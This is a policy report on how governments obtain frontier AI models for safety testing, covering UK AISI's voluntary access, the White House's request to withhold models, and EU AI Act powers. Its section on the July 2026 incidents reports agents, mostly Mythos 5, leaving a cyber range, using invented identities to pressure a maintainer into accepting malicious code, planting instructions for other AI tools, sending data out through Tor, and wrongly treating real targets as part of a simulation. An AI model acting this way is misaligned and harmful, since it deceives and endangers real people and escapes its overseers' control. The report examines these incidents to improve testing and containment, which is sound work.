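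These exercises relied mostly on open-weight models. The pilot, the language tests and the hacking tests of July 2025 used no others. The work on fraud and leaks included one closed model as the agent under test and another as a grader. Seah and colleagues don't name these two models, and testers could have done this work through an ordinary paid account. Using open weights meant that governments didn't need contracts, but the network has had little practice testing closed models before release, which is what its members would most like to do.

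Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no later joint exercise published by October 2026. That gap of more than a year is long for such a fast-moving field.

### Countries with institutes but few leading developers

Most of the network's members have few or no leading AI companies at home, so they have little domestic leverage over such companies. Adan and colleagues' records of what each institute did in the three exercises show large differences in how much members could do on their own.

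| Country | Role in the joint exercises | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led or helped lead all three | All three |
| Australia | Ran its own tests and helped analyse results | Second and third |
| Japan | Helped lead the language tests, then translated and checked results | Second |
| South Korea | Translated and checked results, then tried different model settings | Third |
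| Canada | Translated, checked and analysed results | None recorded |
| India | Not a member | None |

"None recorded" means only that the published reports mention no such work. Canada is a rich country, so money alone does not explain the pattern. Canada may have preferred the role it had.

Technical skill does not guarantee early access either. Singapore helped lead the network's first exercise in the autumn of 2024, when Sonnet and o1 came out, but only the British and American institutes took part in the joint evaluations of those models.

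It is harder to establish which of these six countries have their own agreements with US companies, because Adan and colleagues studied the joint exercises, not company contracts. A country that looks dependent in the table may have a direct arrangement with a developer. The agreements between governments show only that Australia and Canada have a formal route to British findings and to each other's, and that Singapore, Japan and South Korea can compare methods through the network. India is not a member of the network, although the members tested models in Hindi and Telugu.

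A government can reasonably rely on a partner's findings for some risks. If AISI finds that a model can break into a common type of server, that finding applies equally in Australia. Sharing findings also saves money and limits how many people have access to an unreleased model, which will appeal to developers worried about leaks.

Joint testing works less well where the result depends on language or local conditions. In the third exercise, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya contributed ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring guides. The published records contain no evidence that Kenya could have rerun a test itself if it had doubted the result.

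A country that relies on a partner's testing is also affected by restrictions on that partner. If the US government or a developer withholds a model from AISI, Australia and Canada lose whatever AISI would have told them about it. Even when AISI gets the model, its contract may prevent it from sharing all its findings.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in joint testing get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. The institutes could arrange this among themselves for open-weight models if each had enough computing power. For a closed model, they would have to persuade the developer to give access to several more foreign governments, although the developer could not be sure that the US government would approve of even one.

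## The UK AI Security Institute and the models withheld from it in September 2026

No British law requires AI companies to show new models to the government. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023, relies on developers to provide models voluntarily and can't stop a release. This arrangement has given AISI deeper access than most outside testers get, but it also left AISI without a legal remedy in September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting it test the model first. Politico reported that month that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers.

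### Access by agreement

AISI receives advanced models under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. On 8 July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had given the institute recent core frontier models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Microsoft signed agreements with both AISI and CAISI in May, but eWeek does not include it among the companies Narayan listed. It may have had no new frontier model to submit.

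The public rarely sees contracts of this kind, so the best guide to their terms is what AISI does with the models it gets. The most valuable thing it gets is control over the safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that, as a "trusted testing partner", it can switch off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. In July 2026 it was running Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that no customer could buy. Both models were already on the market in some form, so AISI's access doesn't end when a model is released. The contracts seem weaker on testing time, since AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

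AISI publishes more about American models than CAISI does. Some of its work describes general trends. *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), reports that in tests AISI published in May 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the tasks would become about 12 times longer in 18 months. Most of the latest models were well ahead of the trend. Findings like this are useful to ministers and don't embarrass any one company.

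AISI also publishes findings about named models. On 4 August it published a report on dangerous behaviour by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a week after discovering it. A second study of Mythos 5 followed on 23 October, the same day as Anthropic's own assessment. The two organisations evidently coordinated, but neither has explained whether Anthropic could have blocked or changed what AISI wrote. The August report is also weak evidence that AISI is free to publish, because outsiders had already come across the behaviour and AISI had to contact several of them, so it could hardly have kept the finding quiet. Its public record doesn't show whether it could publish an equally unwelcome finding about a model still awaiting release.

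### The July 2026 incidents

The August report was about a test that went wrong. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI agent tries to solve a security problem such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to find out what a capable attacker could do with the models.

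Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs went beyond the simulated network and took actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It used several invented online identities to press one of the project's volunteers to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people and left instructions where it reasoned that other AI tools might follow them.

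Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but these percentages are poor estimates of how often either model would do so elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found them and reused its accounts. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity. AISI had also set up some of the tasks wrongly, which led the agent to believe it could succeed only by leaving the permitted area. But in some runs agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the problem properly.

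AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although a few actions had limited effects. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes actions that "impacted real people and organizations". Both descriptions can be true, because a deceptive message affects the person who receives it even if nothing worse follows. The lack of harm was also partly due to luck. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being alert. For example, one member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment.

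The institute then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation and examined the model's written reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently. The study advises evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This advice is sound because a model can give that excuse in any test, so evaluators can learn very little from it about how the model would act outside one.

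### What the incidents changed at AISI

AISI had made several of the choices that allowed this to happen. It had given agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and hadn't reconsidered it quickly enough. It hadn't told the agents what they must not do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons also points out, and it had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran.

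AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, when data began to leave a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, a quick response that AISI emphasises. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, so agents had been acting on the open internet for up to three days before anyone noticed. A developer deciding whether to send AISI its next model would probably care more about that delay than about the speed of the response.

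AISI has since required staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. Its cyber tests used to allow access by default. The institute is building finer controls over what agents can reach, and adding monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens. It is also checking that each task is correctly specified and can be solved in the intended way, and auditing old evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Because AISI was otherwise investigating itself, the independent review it planned by METR is important, but it hadn't settled the scope when it announced the review.

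These changes affect access because when a developer gives a tester a model with its filters switched off, the tester's own network and staff have to provide the protection that the filters normally would. A tester that wants a more dangerous version of a model therefore has to offer better containment. A tester can lose control of what a model does even if it never holds a copy of the weights, so this problem is separate from weight theft, which nobody reported here.

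Tighter containment can also lead AISI to underestimate the danger, because a real attacker has the internet and an agent tested without it may fail at something it could otherwise do. Fine controls are meant to keep most of the realism, for example by letting an agent download common software but not message strangers. They should help, but someone has to decide in advance what to allow, and the July agents found routes that nobody at AISI had expected.

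Other organisations had the same problem. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that month during one of the company's own evaluations. In August Meta disclosed that Irregular, a security firm testing one of its models, had by mistake let the model onto the internet, where it exploited a flaw in an outside service. The developers therefore could not credibly argue that withholding models from a government institute would make testing safe, though they could reasonably ask AISI to show that its repairs worked before it received anything stronger.

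### GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1

Around the start of September, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the test had taken place "only last week" (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The spokesperson did not say how long the test lasted or which version AISI received.

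Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had declined to give it to AISI for testing before release, although similar American organisations had received it. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. People familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and inside AISI (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Some British officials saw it as part of a wider protectionist turn among American technology companies.

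The officials are anonymous, but *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model. Anthropic's launch announcement described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible.

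AISI staff could still have tested Fable 5.1, which came out on the same day, through an ordinary account. But those tests would mostly have been of Fable's safeguards.

Anthropic has not explained why it withheld Mythos 5.1. Its announcement suggests that the US government had some say over who received the model. The Commerce Department had also reserved the right to bring back June's export controls. That gave Anthropic good reason to be careful about foreign access, so it may have withheld the model without a new instruction from the government.

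The July incidents are another possible reason. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and Anthropic had paused outside cyber evaluations, as TechSpot reported. A general pause would not explain why American testers received Mythos 5.1 and AISI did not, but a specific worry about AISI's security might. No one involved has publicly given this reason, so it remains a guess.

### The White House request

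On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them.

Politico's report relied on one person familiar with the matter and one senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. On 25 September a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request is fairly well established because anonymous officials from both governments described it, though neither government announced it. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and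 OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

The security argument has some force, but it is a better reason to tell AISI to keep its findings secret than to make the institute wait. If a new model can find flaws in software that American hospitals and power companies use, the US government would want to know before more people have the model. But AISI is a government institute that had worked with CAISI for two years, and its staff could help find and fix those flaws.

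The American official also told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This seems to conflict with the earlier record. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier, and both AISI and the US government had worked on Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch. The claim could still be true if American testers had tested each model first and AISI had tested it afterward, but before release. If so, the policy would have given AISI less time to test without excluding it. But the White House hadn't published such a policy, and Executive Order 14409 contains no rule about foreign institutes.

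It is also unclear what happened to the three models launched on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic declined to submit. The evidence for this is Politico's account of the White House's request, which does not establish what each company did. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, citing Mythos 5.1. OpenAI may have withheld its two models, shared them late or shared them before the request arrived.

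The White House's request also does not explain why AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House "ordered" companies in September to stop sharing models and that this prompted Anthropic's decision. But Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and would have had to decide earlier who could test it. An unreported request in August could have been the cause. Politico and Reuters also described a request rather than an order, and nobody has identified a legal power behind it. The 2024 memorandum between the UK and US governments gave AISI no right to any company's model.

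A request from Washington may have been enough to make the companies withhold their models from AISI. Anthropic had lost two products for most of June after a disagreement with Washington, and OpenAI had limited its launch of GPT-5.6 because officials asked. Refusing AISI would have much smaller consequences for either company, because Britain had no penalty to impose.

### The reversal and Mythos 5.2

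On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. According to Butcher's summary, AISI would again have access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after Narayan had lobbied for it privately. Earlier reports of the request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it isn't clear whether Google DeepMind had ever stopped sharing its models.

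When news of the reversal broke, the *Telegraph* was the only source for it. Reuters attributed its report, which The Straits Times carried, entirely to that newspaper, and the Trump administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. The claim about Narayan's part in the reversal deserves the most caution, because it reflects well on a minister who was due to give a speech on AI security the next day.

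Later events make the reversal more believable. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November with a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes about a new model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review published two days later, reports that the card has a section called "UK AISI Testing". AISI very probably had the model before the public did, since Anthropic would otherwise have had almost no time to include the results.

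This falls well short of showing that AISI regained all its earlier access. The section is in the part of the card about alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), while the tests of cyber abilities are in a different part. AISI may have studied how Mythos 5.2 behaves without measuring how well it can break into a network, or it may have done both and Anthropic may have published only some of the work. A heading also can't show whether American testers went first or how many days AISI had. Even if the White House had dropped its objection, AISI may have received the model too late to influence the release.

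### The government's defence of voluntary testing

The British government once planned to legislate. Responding to a Commons committee while AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, it agreed that Britain needed an AI-specific law. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that ministers promised to consult shortly on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. They also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, mainly to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. A statutory footing would have protected AISI from abolition but would not necessarily have given it a right to access models.

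The emphasis had changed by October 2025, when a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give AISI binding regulatory functions. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Under this approach, the equality regulator deals with a biased hiring tool and the data protection regulator with a leak of personal information, whichever model is involved.

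Narayan gave the fullest defence of this system in February 2026, in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, asked which regulators could block an AI system before anyone used it. Narayan pointed to legal conditions on automated decision-making, but said that most other regulators check compliance after release. Chakrabarti objected that Britain requires prior approval for medicines, which can also do both good and harm.

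Narayan answered that AI is more like the internet than a medicine, because people use it for so many things. Medicines regulators can ask whether a drug treats a particular disease safely, but there is no equivalent question for a general-purpose model, so he preferred to define specific harms and regulate those. Before a model's release, AISI staff could assess it and help the developer reduce the risks. He called this combination "an appropriate starting position".

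This is a reasonable answer for harms that a regulator can put right afterwards. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone attack a power station, because enforcement would come too late. In that case, the defence relies on AISI seeing the model first. When Narayan gave his evidence, AISI's record of access made this seem fairly safe to rely on. In September, AISI's access turned out to depend on a foreign government's approval as well as the company's.

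But voluntary terms may make companies more candid with AISI, as they may with CAISI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. The paper still supports a narrow law on frontier AI that would make AISI independent of ministers and leave the technical details, including those on access to models, to more flexible rules. Another body could then enforce the law while AISI did the testing. This seems sensible, although companies would be less candid with AISI if they expected it to pass everything to that body.

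### The case for a legal right to test

Pressure for legislation grew after the July incidents. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan in a letter of 4 September whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan had already told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. On 23 September, the day before the Politico report, Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

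Two parliamentary committees asked for more than that, for different reasons. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for new legislation in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), after hearing evidence about discrimination, surveillance and sexualised deepfakes. It wanted the law to put responsibility on the companies best able to prevent harm, which often means the developer rather than the business using its product. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, asked for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers in the accompanying announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). A bill on these lines would help people whom AI systems had treated unfairly, but it wouldn't necessarily let AISI test a frontier model for cyber or biological risks before release.

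Before a hearing on 13 October with Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commons business committee published a list of possible questions, including whether the law should require safety testing before release (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). AISI's director and senior officials gave evidence the same afternoon. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said afterwards that officials had admitted the government still hadn't decided how or when to act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

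*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The second is the lack of statutory powers for access to models. Others include the absence of safety evidence before release and the lack of any power to restrict or halt a deployment. The committee praises AISI but observes that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee is right to treat these as separate problems, because a law could entitle AISI to a month with every new model and still leave the company free to ignore its findings.

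The hardest problem for a British law is that, as the committee notes, most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could get around this by requiring companies to let AISI test a model before they sell it to British customers. Companies would have an incentive to comply, and a developer could tell the White House that it was meeting a legal requirement instead of doing AISI a favour.

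But such a law would have done little about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered it only to American organisations, so it would not have triggered a duty tied to British sales. This gap is serious because companies restrict the models they consider most dangerous, and those models can threaten British computer networks wherever their users are. Such a law would have worked better for Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models if their makers planned to sell them in Britain. Even then, if the US government had insisted on testing them first, the companies might have launched later in Britain.

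Parliament would also have to define what companies must submit. eWeek asks whether a legal test should cover only the underlying model or the whole agent, with its tools, passwords and network access. The July incidents support testing the whole agent, because the agents needed an internet connection to do what they did. But a company may sell one model in dozens of products and change them every week, so testing every combination before release would be impossible. A workable law would probably let the tester choose a few configurations, including at least one with the safeguards off.

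The same law would need to set security standards for the tester. At present, a developer that doubts AISI can contain a model can withhold it until those doubts are resolved. A legal right of access would remove that protection, so an independent body would have to check AISI's test environment instead. Voluntary testing could continue, since the law could set a minimum and leave companies free to offer more.

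The government has so far chosen narrower measures. According to Butcher, in October Narayan was preparing amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the duty on operators of critical infrastructure to report security breaches involving AI. The government would learn of attacks after they happened, but the amendments wouldn't help AISI obtain a model. Ministers also hope for an international agreement, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue common safety standards. An agreement that included the United States could deal with the problem of reach better than any British statute, but Washington would have to accept limits on its freedom to decide who tests American models.

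## The European Union's legal power to require access

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order an AI company to give it access to a model, and to fine the company for refusing. This power comes from the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which the AI Office enforces for general-purpose models. The power was not yet in force in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so the Commission had to negotiate for access to that model. CAISI and AISI have no such power over the models they test.

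### When the Commission may evaluate a model

The current text of the Act's *Article 92*, published by the European Commission, gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a general-purpose model. One is to check whether the provider, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, is complying with the Act. The Office must first request information under Article 91, and it can evaluate the model on this ground only if that information is insufficient.

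The Office may also investigate "systemic risks at Union level", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control. This ground covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's top category. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs to it. The Office doesn't have to send written questions first, which could save weeks in an emergency. On either ground, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

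The Office may investigate systemic risk after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office. The panel adopts alerts by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Office can also act without an alert.

The Commission may do the testing itself or appoint independent experts, including panel members. It may request access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts to a model and receive answers, or through other technical means, including source code. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the fines for refusal. Before requesting access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the provider's internal tests and safeguards.

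### The price of refusing

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €100 million would risk up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

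The Commission can fine a company for intentionally or negligently failing to provide access, without having to prove that the model is dangerous or that the company broke any other rule. Either would be hard to prove without access to the model.

A fine would take time. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the amount. A company in a close race with its rivals might accept the risk of a fine to keep a model private for a few more months. Daily penalties would put more pressure on a company that refused access, but Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" without setting a rate for them.

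The more serious threat is losing the European market. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission may also require the provider to reduce that risk. Unlike CAISI and AISI, the Commission can therefore act on what it finds when it tests a model.

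### What an access decision can demand

The European Commission adopted the detailed procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, on 20 July 2026. They took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

A decision requesting access must specify the conditions, the time limit, and the technical means, tools and components that the provider has to supply. It may also set minimum standards for speed and capacity. Without them, a company could grant access but make it too slow to use. At ten answers a minute, for example, a set of 100,000 test questions would take about a week.

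The regulation lists several forms of access that the Commission may demand:

- an API, which is roughly what a paying customer has
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define
- the source code
- the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction, which could include changing a model's activations to see how its answers change.

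The Commission may require as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more. On paper, this goes further than the deepest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose, which does not include the weights. But the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a provider could object to a demand for weights if the Commission only wanted to ask the model questions about biology.

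The regulation does not specify whether the Commission could take a copy of the weights or would have to work with them on the provider's computers. Working on the provider's computers would be much more secure, and evaluators rarely need their own copy.

A model with reduced safeguards is not on the list either, although it is usually what testers need most. The Commission could still make a good case for requiring one. Providers must ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede the evaluation, and a filter that blocks most cyber requests would clearly impede a test of cyber skills. If the company's staff already use a helpful-only version, employee-level access would include it. It is less certain that the Commission could make a company train such a version if none existed, but skilled evaluators with access to the weights could remove the refusals themselves.

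### Turning off the logs

The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. With such logs, a provider could read the test questions and train its next model to answer them well. It could also work out which risk worried the Commission and prepare its defence before the evaluation finished.

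Logs are also a security measure. If an evaluator misused a model with its safeguards off, or an agent escaped the test environment, the developer's records might be the quickest way to find out what happened. The Commission's evaluators could lose control of an agent, as AISI did in July, and the developer would have even less chance of noticing. The regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own record while the developer's logging is off. The Commission would be wise to keep one anyway, and perhaps to let an independent person hold it.

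### Emergency measures

Before it opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can obtain information, evaluate models and request measures. It can also order interim measures at that stage, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market".

Three conditions apply: the matter must be urgent, there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the Commission must have found prima facie (on a first look at the evidence) that the provider has infringed the Act. A dangerous model therefore doesn't meet the conditions if its provider has followed the rules. But refusing access might count as the infringement, in which case the Commission could keep a model off the market because its provider would not let anyone examine it.

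This procedure has clearer conditions than the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the regulation sets no maximum duration for an interim measure, a weakness it shares with that order. A provider might also challenge the regulation's legal basis. The AI Act requires the Commission to write procedural rules for evaluations and fines, and a court could decide that a power to block a model before proceedings begin goes beyond procedure.

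### Who may test on the Commission's behalf

The Commission will probably need outside experts. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to the title of Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that the Commission wants to draw on specialised AI safety firms as well as the Scientific Panel, because it has limited resources and competes with industry for talent.

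The regulation gives the Commission three ways to choose experts. It can publish a call for expressions of interest and may use it to create a standing list, from which it can later appoint people without another selection round. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. It can also buy the work under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. The standing list would be the most useful in a crisis, since the Commission could check the firms' independence and security in advance.

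When it assesses whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider:

- any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider
- any earlier appointment to carry out evaluations for the Commission
- any contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

Experts must declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment, and keep what they see confidential. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has, or can use, suitable information security protocols, and the expert must maintain them until the work ends. Allowing experts to use another organisation's protocols helps individual academics, who could work in that organisation's secure laboratory.

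A provider can send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert, but it has no veto. The Commission may end an appointment if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. This standard is high enough to stop a company from delaying an evaluation with weak complaints. The Commission may also end an appointment if the expert's circumstances change enough to cast serious doubt on their independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

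### The problem for experienced evaluators

The rule on contracts, read strictly, would count against many of the people who know model testing best. Testing a closed model before release normally requires an agreement with the developer, and the regulation refers to "contractual relationships" without limiting them to paid work. A non-profit might therefore have to declare an access agreement even if it involved no payment.

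Suppose an evaluator's contract with one developer ended in March 2026, and in February 2027 the Commission wanted the evaluator to test a different developer's model. The contract would still count, because the rule covers every provider and less than 12 months would have passed. By May the 12 months would be over, but the Commission could look further back because the rule sets a period of "at least" 12 months.

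The regulation does not disqualify such an evaluator, though. It requires the Commission to take the contracts "into account", so the Commission can distinguish between a firm that earns most of its income from one developer and a non-profit that tested a rival's model for two weeks. It will probably have to make such distinctions, because rejecting everyone with a recent contract would leave mainly academics and government laboratories, many of whom have never tested a closed frontier model with its safeguards off.

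The rules may still discourage evaluators from applying. An evaluator must remain independent during the appointment, so it might have to turn down work from developers, who are also its main source of early access to models. A small organisation could lose a year of such access for one Commission project. The Commission must also consider any previous work an evaluator has done for it, even though the standing list is meant for repeated use. Larger organisations can withstand these losses more easily, and university researchers without developer contracts would be affected least.

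Some strictness is justified, because an evaluator that hopes for another contract from a developer has a reason to be lenient with it. A sensible compromise would be to publish each expert's contracts and exclude only experts with a current or recent financial tie to the provider under evaluation. The Commission could then use people who learned their skills at other companies.

### What the Code of Practice asks of companies

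The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives external evaluators another way to get access to a model. The code is voluntary, and companies use it to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers evaluations, and Meta did not sign.

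Before releasing a model with systemic risk, signatories to the code commit to having qualified independent evaluators test it, in addition to their own staff. However, a company can skip the external tests if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed an assessment. It can also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

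Evaluation teams should get enough access, information, computing power and time. The code's examples include access to the model's activations, gradients, chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, and at least 20 working days for most tests, but the company decides what is appropriate.

After release, signatories also agree to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly, and normally not to delay publication of findings by more than 30 working days.

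| | Code of Practice | Commission's power under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The Commission |
| Timing | Before release and while the model is on the market | Probably only once the model is on the EU market |
| Depth | What the developer considers appropriate | What the decision specifies, up to employee-level access and beyond |
| Publication | Evaluators may publish, usually after a limited delay | Experts must keep sensitive information confidential |
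| Companies affected | Signatories | Every provider that the Act covers |
| If the developer refuses | It must show compliance with the Act in another way | The Commission can fine it |

The code is better on timing and openness because an evaluator working under it can find a flaw while the developer can still change the model, and can later tell the public about it. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish its evaluators' findings. The Commission's power applies to Meta, unlike the code, and is better where a company has something to hide, because the company cannot choose a friendly tester or decide how much to show.

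The code encourages developers to sign contracts with outside evaluators, but those contracts count against the evaluators when the Commission looks for independent experts.

### Models outside the European market

The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so being based in San Francisco doesn't exempt OpenAI from an access decision. But the Act doesn't seem to cover a model that nobody in the EU can obtain, so the Commission would probably have had no more right than AISI to test Mythos 5.1 at its US-only launch.

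The Commission may have a way around this for models such as Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same underneath. If a court treated them as a single model, the Commission could rely on Fable's European release to demand access to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could reply that the product on the European market is Fable with its classifiers. The Commission would have the better argument, because the Act regulates models separately from the systems that companies build around them.

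Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). Until then, the Commission would struggle to justify checking whether one of these models complies, though the wording of Article 92 might still allow it to investigate a systemic risk.

### Models before release

The Commission's power is weakest before a launch, when outside testing is most useful. Article 92 covers only general-purpose AI models, and the Act's definition of these excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* sets out. The Commission's power therefore appears not to cover a model still under test in the developer's laboratory.

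Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This claim is probably too strong, but the Commission has some arguments for it. A company has to tell the Commission once it realises that a model it is building will rank among the most advanced, so the Act imposes some duties before launch. The power to order interim measures also suggests that the Commission expects to act before a model reaches customers.

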